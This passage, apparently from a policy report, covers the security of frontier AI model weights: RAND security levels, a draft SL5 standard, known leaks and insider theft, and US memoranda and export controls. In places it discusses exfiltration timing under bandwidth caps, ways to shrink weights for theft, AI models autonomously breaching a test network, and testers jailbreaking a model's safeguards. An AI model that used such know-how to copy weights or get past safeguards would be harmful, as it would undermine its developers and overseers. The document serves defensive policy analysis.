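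The number of layers rises because each independent layer lowers an attacker's chance of getting through them all. If the attacker has a one-in-ten chance of getting through any given layer and the layers are independent, the chance of getting through two is 1 in 100, through four 1 in 10,000, and through eight 1 in 100 million. Real layers share suppliers, administrators and mistakes, so the actual gain is much smaller. For example, a corrupt administrator with authority over all eight might defeat them within hours.

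RAND said that SL5 was "currently not possible". One obstacle was that frontier models earn money by answering customers over the internet, and RAND believed that no off-the-shelf method could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Its SL5 design made an exception for models in commercial use and called for research on a new kind of device to protect them. Banks already use sealed boxes, called hardware security modules, that apply a secret key without revealing it. The new device would use a model's weights without revealing them.

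Companies would also have to rethink how they build data centres, which could take years. They would need to know how the best foreign intelligence services work and which job applicants those services have recruited, and intelligence agencies hold most of that information. RAND concluded that companies would probably need help from the national security community.

### Why the speed of outgoing data matters

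The hardware limit on outgoing data relies on the one property of weights that favours the defender, which is their size. A model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 10¹² bytes, or 1 terabyte. An ordinary fast connection of 1 gigabit per second carries 1.25 × 10⁸ bytes each second:

10¹² ÷ (1.25 × 10⁸) = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

If hardware caps everything that leaves the system at 1 megabyte per second:

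10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days

An intruder who starts copying the weights at midnight over the fast connection finishes before the day shift arrives. The cap gives the security team more than a week and a half to detect the theft, even if the intruder uses all the permitted bandwidth, which crowds out legitimate traffic and attracts attention. An intruder who uses only 1 percent of the bandwidth to avoid notice needs more than three years, by which time the model is obsolete. The cap has to be in hardware because an intruder who has taken over the software could remove a software limit.

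RAND's experts argued heatedly over capping the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Some thought it extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought it ineffective and ruinous to normal work. Both could be right, about different systems. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so a cap of 1 megabyte per second allows about 250,000 tokens per second, enough for 5,000 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens per second each. That is ample for a company's own researchers. But a public service that sends out 25 million tokens per second needs 100 megabytes per second, and at that rate the weights could leave in 2.8 hours. The developer can split the service among many sites with a low cap at each, but then it must guard a copy of the weights at every site.

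Thieves can also shrink the file by rounding each weight to half a byte, which cuts the transfer time from 11.6 days to 5.8 but usually reduces the model's quality somewhat. A cap on network transfers also does not prevent someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

### A draft standard for the highest level

RAND wrote its benchmarks as a guide for security teams and said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun to write a standard for SL5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They lead the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that draws on about 100 technical specialists, including security engineers from frontier labs. The task force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. The first draft concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings,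 chips and vetted staff.

The draft calls for a network with no outside connections. Within it, the weights sit in "weight enclaves", each confined to a single site. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and staff may not write and try out code there interactively. Hardware caps how much data can leave. To keep legitimate traffic under the cap, the draft suggests that an enclave send on only a model's final answer, without its written reasoning.

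Data too large for the cap would travel between enclaves on encrypted drives. That could make it impossible to train one model across distant data centres, because the chips have to exchange large updates throughout training. The draft mentions a workaround in which sites swap updates once a day by physical delivery, but calls it speculative.

The buildings would follow an adapted version of the rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive secrets. They would have no windows or wireless devices, and every entrance would have a pair of interlocking doors so that nobody could slip in behind a colleague. Because equipment leaks faint radio signals that a nearby spy might decode, shielded racks around the most sensitive machines would have to weaken those signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billionfold cut in power.

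The AI chips would have to protect the weights even if an attacker controlled the server around them, which current chips don't fully do. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on the server's main processor, and commercial designs don't try to withstand physical attack. Chip makers need years to add these protections, which is one reason the task force wants labs to negotiate with them now.

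Staff would fall into five tiers. Everyone would complete a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. People in the third tier would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those in the fourth would have to give notice of travel. Only people in the fifth tier could enter the secure areas unescorted, and always in pairs. They would accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company, and the company would rescreen them every 13 months.

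According to the draft, private vetting probably isn't enough against the most capable states, because a private employer can't search intelligence files. The draft also leaves open whether anyone can reliably detect data that an enemy has poisoned to corrupt a model, and whether encryption can protect long-distance links well enough.

The draft also leaves the commercial problem RAND raised largely unsolved. Its main use case is a lab close to automating its own research, where a model is worth more used internally than sold. A network without outside connections suits that lab, but it can't serve customers over the internet. A developer that wants to sell the same model would still have to keep another copy somewhere less secure.

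### How secure the leading developers are

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and early limits on outgoing data. It aimed them mainly at sophisticated attackers without state backing. Fifteen months later, it still did not claim it could stop states. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic called its protection of models at or above the level of Claude Opus 4 insufficient, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic put sophisticated insiders, and state hackers who chain together new zero-days, "out of scope" for its safeguards. It added that no other frontier developer met that standard either.

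Constantin (2026), citing a *Financial Times* story, reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that Anthropic and OpenAI have been recruiting from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies. In the same article, the head of Strider, a firm that tracks state-backed espionage, said that foreign services target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries.

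On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that outside assessments put both companies at or just below SL3. That would make them reasonably safe from criminals but not from Chinese state hackers. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Mehta, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

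The evidence for the rating is thin. According to Faisal, it came from two unnamed people, Reuters couldn't verify it, and Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessment without access to the company's internal systems. Outsiders can't see much of what separates SL2 from SL3, such as how many people can read the weights. But Anthropic concedes the broader conclusion that a capable state could probably get in, so that conclusion doesn't depend on the rating.

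### When intrusion becomes cheap

RAND measured attackers by people, time and money because skilled hacking used to need all three. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a result on December 1, 2026 that weakens the connection between skill and those resources. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* describes a test on the institute's hardest simulated company network, which the institute had hardened and built with no deliberate way in. OpenAI's two models took over the network unaided in every completed run and did original security research to do so. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, so the $1,000 that RAND allowed an amateur attacker would pay for five such attacks.

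The conditions favoured the attacker because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Progress has still been rapid. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded on this network, and no model had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until April 2026.

In September 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of a Claude model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. Rao (2026) notes in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that they did so as part of a bug-hunting programme. Even after breaking into a company's systems, an intruder should still face further barriers to copying its weights.

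That month Anthropic published a threat report that, as CyberScoop described it, found AI had removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. States still have the advantages of patience, spies, legal power over their own companies, and money to bribe people. A model can write attack software, but stealing weights by getting a job at a data centre or carrying out a drive still requires a person.

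RAND assigned each protective measure to the lowest level on its scale whose attacker could plausibly use the route it blocks, and it judged plausibility as of 2024. If cheap AI puts more routes within reach of criminals, some SL4 measures are now needed to provide the protection intended at SL3. A company could complete the whole 2024 checklist for SL3 and still be vulnerable to an ordinary criminal gang. One theft may also lead to others, since a thief can use a stolen model to attack another lab.

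### Known thefts and leaks

There is no publicly confirmed case of a foreign state stealing the weights of a closed frontier model. RAND counted one definite leak of a leading model's weights and arguably a second. In March 2023, Meta was sharing the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers when someone posted them online. In January 2024, the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that a model close to GPT-4 in performance had leaked, and blamed an employee of an early customer. In both cases, someone outside the developer already had a copy, so no one had to break into the developer's systems.

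The best-documented theft from an American AI company involved know-how. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to prosecutors, in May 2022 he began copying confidential material into a notes program on his company laptop, converting it to PDFs, and uploading them to a personal account. He took more than 1,000 files in about a year. The files described Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and the network hardware that connects them. Meanwhile, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. Google first noticed suspicious uploads in December 2023, about nineteen months after they began.

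A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025, prosecutors expanded the case to seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. A San Francisco jury convicted him on all fourteen counts in January 2026. The evidence of intent included his application to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government, in which he wrote about helping China reach international standards in computing infrastructure.

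The case proves that one insider could take some of a leading lab's most valuable secrets for a year without being stopped, but not that anyone could have taken weights from Google the same way. Weights can take up a terabyte, far more than a thousand documents, and can contain a trillion numbers, which is too many for a person to retype as they could a design.

No theft of frontier weights by China or Russia has been publicly documented, so any claim that either country holds them is an inference. Both have the motive and the means, and Anthropic admits it can't keep such attackers out. RAND observed that state-level intruders typically stay hidden for years, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence that no theft has occurred. But there would also be no public case if foreign states had tried and failed, or had found easier ways to get what they wanted.

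### Secrets that people carry

A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers the kind of knowledge Ding took. It defines algorithmic insights as new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems noticeably better or cheaper. It cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. At that rate, a competitor whose methods are two years old would need about eight times as much computing for the same result. For a Chinese lab short of advanced chips, stolen insights could therefore be worth more than a shipment of chips.

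Research insights are harder to guard than weights. Researchers need them for their daily work, so a company can't confine them to a few machines as it can with weights. They spread through code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Limiting the rate of outgoing data doesn't help, because a 3,000-byte summary takes only 0.003 seconds to send at 1 megabyte per second. In 2024 the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had read OpenAI employees' internal discussions of the company's technology in 2023, but had not reached the systems that held the models.

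Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack routes and five security levels for insights, which parallel those for weights. Their participants thought even amateurs could exploit weaknesses in people and procedures. Many losses need no attacker, as when an employee says too much over dinner or in a conference talk. The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, in which each person learns only what the job requires and very few know the whole design.

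The two lower levels are ordinary good practice, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think labs can probably begin on the third now. The upper two would change what it is like to work at a lab, because they involve isolated rooms, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and conversations. They expect the conflict with productivity to be sharper than it is when protecting weights. Researchers who can't discuss their work with colleagues duplicate each other's work and miss mistakes that someone else would have spotted.

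### The argument over state-proof security

The case for SL4 or SL5 depends on what a thief would gain from the weights. According to Mehta, US officials disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software able to break certain encryption standards, which protect financial systems and national security information. If models can help make discoveries of that kind, whoever steals them gains an intelligence tool as well as a commercial product. The draft standard adds that models could speed up AI research itself, so a single theft could close a gap of years. Secure buildings and chips take so long to produce that a lab would be too late if it started only after a confirmed theft.

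Protection on that scale slows research. Rosen told the *Financial Times* that the labs would have to isolate systems, tighten control of suppliers, and restrict employees' access, which could delay new models. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that burden productivity and office culture. Some insisted that only a few dozen people could have access to the weights, and others called that limit unnecessary or unworkable. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, says the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". The strongest reason for a legal requirement is that a company that accepts the delay alone falls behind domestic rivals that don't. A uniform rule would remove that disadvantage at home, but not against labs in China.

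Screening would fall hardest on foreign staff. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated that in 2022 researchers who began their studies in China made up 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions, slightly more than those from the United States. RAND's SL5 benchmark calls for protection equivalent to that of top secret intelligence, and the US government normally grants clearances for such material only to citizens. A private company can't adopt that rule on its own, because federal law restricts hiring by citizenship unless another law or a government contract requires it.

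Ding's case shows that the risk is real, but nationality is a poor guide to who poses it. Spies also recruit citizens, and they can put pressure on anyone with relatives abroad. A lab that drove out its Chinese researchers would lose some of them, and what they know, to the competitors it fears. Limiting what each employee can see would protect against insiders of any nationality.

Labs that seek SL5 would also come to depend on the government. The draft standard suggests that they may need classified contracts or new legislation to vet staff properly, and notes that the best network encryption devices are available only to agencies and their contractors. Some forms of help would barely reduce a company's independence. Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise, and the June 2026 executive order also addresses help with data-center security. But an agency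 that grants clearances to a lab's employees can also withdraw them, which would prevent the lab from working on its own model. RAND's levels offer no protection against that kind of pressure because they are designed to stop foreign thieves.

Several of RAND's experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The US government's record gives this view some support. RAND lists US intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. In 2026, an official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model had found flaws in highly secure government systems during a test, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. If networks built for state secrets have such flaws, a commercial lab's network very probably has them too.

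However, weights don't have to stay secret for as long as most state secrets. Models become outdated so quickly that a defense that delays a thief by a year achieves most of its purpose, and one that raises a state's cost from $10 million to $1 billion will deter some attempts. The more serious concern is that even perfect protection of the weights can't prevent distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models on a huge scale.

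## The 2024 national security memorandum and the 2025 export control on weights

The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, made protecting AI companies from foreign spies a task for the national security agencies. President Biden issued it on October 24, 2024, five months after RAND published its security levels. Less than three months later, the Commerce Department added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the export control list, the first time the list had covered weights. The memorandum gave orders to agencies and imposed no duties on AI companies, while the export rule bound companies but did not regulate how they secured weights within the United States.

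### A lead that private companies hold

Much of NSM-25 deals with how the military and the intelligence agencies should use AI, but its argument about security begins with who builds the technology. Biden noted that national security institutions had pioneered radar, GPS and nuclear propulsion, whereas the shift in AI had happened "mostly outside of Government". Private companies owned much of the computing power and employed many of the experts behind it. A foreign state could therefore take the American lead without breaching a government network, and protecting the government's own secrets would not prevent this.

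Biden thought it almost certain that foreign states wanted American AI work for their own security purposes. He noted that they had previously used research partnerships, investments, insiders and hacking to gain access to American science. He made it federal policy to protect the AI property of companies, universities and civil society groups from foreign intelligence services, and to help those organisations where necessary. The memorandum calls the most valuable targets "critical technical artifacts", meaning things that would make a powerful model much cheaper to recreate, obtain or use. The weights of a trained model are the clearest example.

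There is also an economic case for the policy. A developer that loses its weights to a foreign state keeps its own copy and most of its customers, while the rest of the country bears much of the damage, including any attacks the thief carries out with the model. Even a well-run company will therefore spend too little on security if it counts only its own losses. That is a good reason for the government to step in with requirements or subsidies, but NSM-25 made only a general offer of help.

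The memorandum gave the staff of the National Security Council and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to review American intelligence priorities and recommend changes that would help agencies spot foreign operations against AI companies and chip makers. It gave the Director's office, working with the Defense Department and others, 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and the most plausible ways for foreigners to disrupt or compromise them. The agencies then had to reduce those risks as far as the law allowed. This work could have given companies some of the knowledge RAND thought they lacked about how the best foreign intelligence services operate.

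The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign stakes in American companies and can impose conditions on them. Biden also instructed it to consider, where appropriate, whether a deal would give foreigners access to training techniques, algorithmic improvements or critical technical artifacts. This was the only one of these measures that could directly constrain an AI company, and only if the company took foreign investment.

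The 90 days ended on January 22, 2025, two days after Biden left office, so both intelligence deadlines fell to his successor. Such work is normally secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of it the agencies did.

NSM-25 also made it a national security priority to help highly skilled foreign AI workers come to the United States, with appropriate vetting. President Biden accepted the added risk of spying because, as the memorandum put it, the US AI industry rests in substantial part on the insights of people who moved to America.

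### Who tests a model, and for what

NSM-25 divided the testing of models according to subject and to whether the tests needed secret information.

| Tester | Subjects | Setting | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute (Commerce Department) | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, autonomous behavior | Unclassified | Preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before release, within 180 days |
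| National Security Agency (NSA), through its AI Security Center | Offensive cyber operations | Classified | Ability to test models quickly, within 120 days |
| Department of Energy, mainly through its nuclear security agency | Nuclear and radiological risks | Classified and unclassified | Ability to test models quickly, within 120 days; initial evaluation of a frontier model within 180 days |

This division of testing makes sense because a tester has to know the right answer. Judging a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon requires comparing it with real weapon designs, which are secret under the Atomic Energy Act. To test hacking ability, the institute could use publicly known software flaws and practice networks. The NSA could also check whether a model had found flaws or methods that governments keep secret.

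The AI Safety Institute was the companies' main contact. If any agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer and pass on advice about reducing the risk. Other agencies had to give the institute their test results within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. Because of those rules, a developer might learn that its model had alarmed the NSA without learning enough to fix the problem. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it might have reasons to withhold a new method of attack it found in a company's model.

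All this testing depended on the companies' consent. The institute already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, but even its target of testing two models was "subject to private sector cooperation". Classified testing also created more copies to guard, because the Energy Department had to prepare for the "rapid and secure transfer" of companies' models to its own facilities.

NSM-25 is no longer in force. It stayed in effect after the 2023 executive order that called for it was revoked, but on June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which "rescinds and replaces" it, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The White House called NSM-25 outdated and blamed it for "ideological mandates" and for making the military dependent on single vendors.

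Trump kept the part of the policy that deals with spying on AI companies, which neither complaint was about. The new memorandum directs agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, as DiMolfetta reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). It also covers distillation by Chinese companies, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. Presidents of both parties have now treated the security of private AI labs as a national security matter.

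### Weights on the control list

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, released its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office. Most of the rule concerned how many advanced chips each country could buy, but it also included a new control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

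Every item on the export control list has a code, called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which exporters use to look up which destinations require a licence. BIS created ECCN 4E091 for weights. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, which in export law means information rather than equipment or software.

The code applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the 2023 order. A model with 400 billion weights and 90 trillion tokens of training text is well over it:

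6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (9 × 10¹³) = 2.16 × 10²⁶ operations

The 2025 control exempted published weights. A developer that posted a model online for anyone to download needed no licence, even though Chinese users could download it too. US export rules generally treat published technology this way. BIS also intended to exempt closed models less powerful than the best published one, since foreign buyers could already get something better for free. The set of controlled models would therefore have shrunk whenever anyone, including a Chinese lab, published a stronger model.

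The rule also covered some weights that had never been in the United States. The US government has long claimed control over certain foreign-made goods because their makers used American technology, and BIS extended this claim to weights. For example, a company in Abu Dhabi that used advanced American chips to train a model above the threshold would have needed a US licence to send the weights to China, even if no American had worked on the model.

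Cloud companies had a related duty to treat certain training runs as a warning sign that the finished weights might be diverted, and to check whether the weights could go to a destination that required a licence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, describes this duty in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).

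### London, Warsaw and Shanghai

*What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a commentary by the law firm Jenner & Block, explains that the rule sorted countries into three groups. The top group was the United States' 18 closest partners on AI, including Britain, Canada and Australia. The bottom group was the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. Most other countries, including Poland, a NATO ally, were in the middle group.

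No one could export controlled weights to the embargoed countries. Elsewhere abroad, only companies with headquarters in the top group could store them, in data centres that met strict security standards. An American developer that wanted to put its 2.16 × 10²⁶-operation model on a foreign server would have faced these answers, leaving aside any special licence:

| Location of the server | Run by an American company | Run by a local company |
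|---|---|---|
| London | Yes, if the data centre is secure enough | Yes, on the same terms |
| Warsaw | Yes, if the data centre is secure enough | No |
| Shanghai | No | No |

Outside the embargoed countries, whether a company could hold the weights depended more on where it was based than on where its servers were. A Polish company couldn't hold them in Warsaw, for example, even though an American company could. One justification is that a government can give orders to companies based in its territory, so a company's headquarters are a rough guide to whose orders it will follow, though a much weaker guide to how well it guards its servers.

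The Polish company could still have used the model. The rule controlled the model's weights but not its answers, so customers in Warsaw could have sent questions to a server in London. BIS had held for years that letting a foreigner use software on an American server, without being able to download it, is not an export. The law firm Wiley traces that position in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

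The security standards covered computer networks, buildings, staff and suppliers, as RAND's levels do, but they were conditions for keeping weights abroad and didn't apply to the original copy in the United States. A developer could have met the standards in London while keeping the same weights on a poorly secured server in California. The licence requirement could stop a company from handing its weights to a risky partner, but it couldn't stop theft, and the security standards could make only the foreign copies harder to steal.

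### The case for the rule and the objections

BIS wanted to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted its security terms, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) explains. Jenner & Block add that the government wanted to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries and was responding partly to the ambitions of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

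The strongest argument for export controls on weights was that chip controls alone leave a gap, because a country that can't buy enough chips to train a frontier model may still have enough to run one that has already been trained.

The loudest objections were about chips. Nvidia called the rule misguided and complained that it covered technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. Oracle, which rents out computing power, predicted that Chinese rivals would gain much of the world market because of the rule. In April 2025 seven Republican senators wrote to the commerce secretary that foreign buyers would turn to "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes.

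In the short run, China had few chips to offer other countries. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year and that most or all would go to Chinese companies. The senators' warning is more persuasive over a longer period, because countries that can't count on American chips have a reason to pay for alternatives.

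Their argument applies differently to weights. Chinese developers publish strong models for free, so a Polish company that couldn't get a copy of an American model could download a Chinese one. But American developers of closed models rarely give outside companies their weights. They sell access over the internet, which the rule didn't restrict, so the weight control would probably have cost them few sales.

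American cloud companies had more reason to object to the rule. Those that wanted to exceed the chip limits in the middle group of countries had to keep 75 percent of their AI computing power in the top group, and they faced new reporting duties. But the rule's controls on weights favoured them, because only they and competitors from other top-group countries, not local companies, could host controlled models in places like Warsaw or Abu Dhabi.

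Allies disliked the rule partly because of that advantage. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group, and the European Commission objected to treating members of a single market differently. The reply was that a country could negotiate with Washington for more chips, and that its citizens could still use American models hosted elsewhere. This answers the complaint about access fairly well, but it does not explain why a Portuguese company should be trusted less with model weights than a Spanish one.

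In *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, Massey (2025) argues that open-source software escapes trade and investment controls because people can obtain it without a transaction that the government could block. The 2025 export control exempted published weights, so a developer could in principle avoid the licence requirement by publishing its model. Publication would give China more than any single export.

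The exemption for published weights was a limited loophole, because a company that sells access to its model has little reason to give the model away just to avoid a licence. Closing the loophole would also have been legally risky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on a later dispute, connects the exemption for published material with the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. But the exemption meant that the rule could not restrict models whose developers wanted to publish them, however capable the models became.

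BIS had fairly strong legal authority over closed weights. The same essay calls giving someone access to weights "probably a technology release", the kind of transfer that export law regulates. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which mandates controls on emerging technologies, also supported the control on weights, so BIS didn't need to stretch the Defense Production Act.

### A rescission by press release

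On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were to become binding, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), the department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with regulation and undermined diplomatic relations. BIS also called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". None of these complaints was specific to weights, but the weight control was rescinded along with the chip limits because Biden's officials had put both in the same rule.

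But a press release can't repeal a regulation, and Commerce had not published the required notice in the Federal Register. The department put out two versions of its announcement. In one it had "announced" a rescission, and in the other it had "initiated" one. Kessler had told officials not to enforce the rule, but its text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce official, called this "really scary" and said she would advise a client to comply with the published rules, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025).

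GAO examined the press release's legal effect at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect, so that Congress can reject them. Commerce argued that the press release was not a rule because it only began a process and told the public how officials would use their discretion.

On May 12, 2026, GAO concluded that Commerce should have submitted to Congress its order not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but not its planned repeal of the rule. The repeal was not yet final, so Congress had nothing to review, and the AI Diffusion Rule "remains legally in effect". GAO considered the order a rule in its own right because it did more than choose which violations to pursue first, which agencies may do. It excused everyone from every requirement, changing companies' obligations as much as a repeal would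 have.

GAO can't compel an agency to enforce a regulation, so its decision changed little in practice, but it did leave companies with some legal risk. Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, noted that the government has five years to pursue export violations and advised companies to keep checking their exports of covered weights against the rule. A company that had relied on a public promise from BIS would have a good defense, but a later administration might view the promise differently.

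Legal scholars were also confused about whether the rule on weights was still in force. In June 2026 Commerce restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models by sending the company a letter. The Harvard Law Review essay says that the department was unlikely to have used the control list instead, because BIS had rescinded the rule in May 2025. According to GAO, however, ECCN 4E091 was still law that June. Even so, it would have been poorly suited to the purpose, because the department had publicly refused to enforce it and it covered only weights, while the letter also covered foreigners' use of the models.

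BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS said it had never enforced the rule. The 2018 act exempts export rules from the usual requirement to take public comments first, so BIS could have published the repeal eighteen months earlier.

### No replacement for weights

The May 2025 announcement came with three pieces of guidance on chips, covering the use of advanced Chinese chips, the training of models for weapons or military intelligence in embargoed countries, and ways to spot smuggling. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* (2025) compared the repeal to discarding a working toaster before buying a new one, and pointed out that once it was complete, no export control would stop Chinese developers from renting American chips through the cloud. In early 2026 the administration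 sent a draft rule on AI hardware to other agencies for comment, then withdrew it without explanation, according to a Reuters story cited in 3DTested's *US Govt Revokes Controversial AI Hardware Export Rule*.

The November 2026 rule requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. It also requires licences for most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS saw a high risk of diversion. The rule adds no new controls on model weights and deletes ECCN 4E091, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports.

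Limits on rented chips make it somewhat harder to profit from stolen weights, because a thief needs chips to run them. The new threshold is too high to help much. BIS set it at 12 million points of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

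Training a model with 10²⁶ operations on 760 of these chips would take more than ten years at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, so the rule tightly limits training. But eight of the chips have enough memory to hold a 400-billion-weight model at one byte per weight. A Chinese company could therefore rent 760 chips without crossing the threshold and run 95 copies of a stolen model of that size.

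With ECCN 4E091 gone, the control list has no entry for the weights of frontier models. An American developer sending its weights to Warsaw no longer has to check which company runs the server or how well it is guarded. Even exports to China do not require a licence merely because they contain a frontier model's weights. BIS can still restrict exports to recipients on its blacklists or for uses such as weapons and military intelligence, and it can impose restrictions on a single developer by letter. These powers depend on officials or exporters noticing a specific danger, whereas 4E091 would have applied to every closed model above the threshold from the day its training ended.

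## Repeal, voluntary testing and the Pentagon's threat of compulsion, 2025 to early 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office, in an order that rescinded 78 of President Biden's orders and memoranda, most of them unrelated to technology. In *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, an essay for the free-market James Madison Institute, Loesel (2026) writes that Trump called the duty to share safety tests one of Biden's most "radical practices". But Trump used that phrase for the previous administration's policies in general and gave no reason specific to AI.

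The White House gave its reason for the repeal three days later, in a second order that made "global AI dominance" federal policy. It said that Biden had burdened developers with unnecessary requirements that would stifle innovation and threaten the country's lead. This was a weak criticism of the reporting duty, which would have required little paperwork. Republicans probably cared more about other parts of Biden's order, such as those on discrimination. Their 2024 platform had promised to repeal the order for imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI.

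The second order also told officials to review agencies' actions under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security had never finished its reporting rule, so companies had no further reports to file. Commerce does not appear to have said what it did with the answers to its January 2024 survey. Revoking Biden's order didn't make them public, because section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), not the order, requires confidentiality. Officials may still hold the answers, but a description of a lab's plans and defenses from early 2024 would have lost most of its value within a year or so.

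### Testing by consent

Government testing continued after the repeal because it did not depend on the reporting duty. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after release. They also agreed to work with the institute on ways to measure and reduce risks.

That autumn the institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly known methods. They told Anthropic and later published the result, noting that other developers' models had similar weaknesses. Anthropic was free to release the model and had done so by the time the result was published.

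Trump's officials kept the agreements but renamed the institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name and complaining that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". CAISI kept testing models for risks related to hacking and to biological and chemical weapons. It also became responsible for examining foreign models for back doors and other flaws, and for opposing foreign rules that the department considered burdensome for American companies.

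The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 confirmed CAISI's role as the lead evaluator of frontier models for national security risks, working with the developers and with agencies that have expertise in weapons and hacking. The plan also called for several agencies to recruit leading AI researchers. It called for the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies to work with American developers to protect their work from hackers and insiders, but it set no deadline or minimum standard. It also called for technical standards for data centres that could resist attacks by the most capable states, which is roughly RAND's SL5, but these standards were for centres that serve the military and the intelligence agencies, not for companies' own servers.

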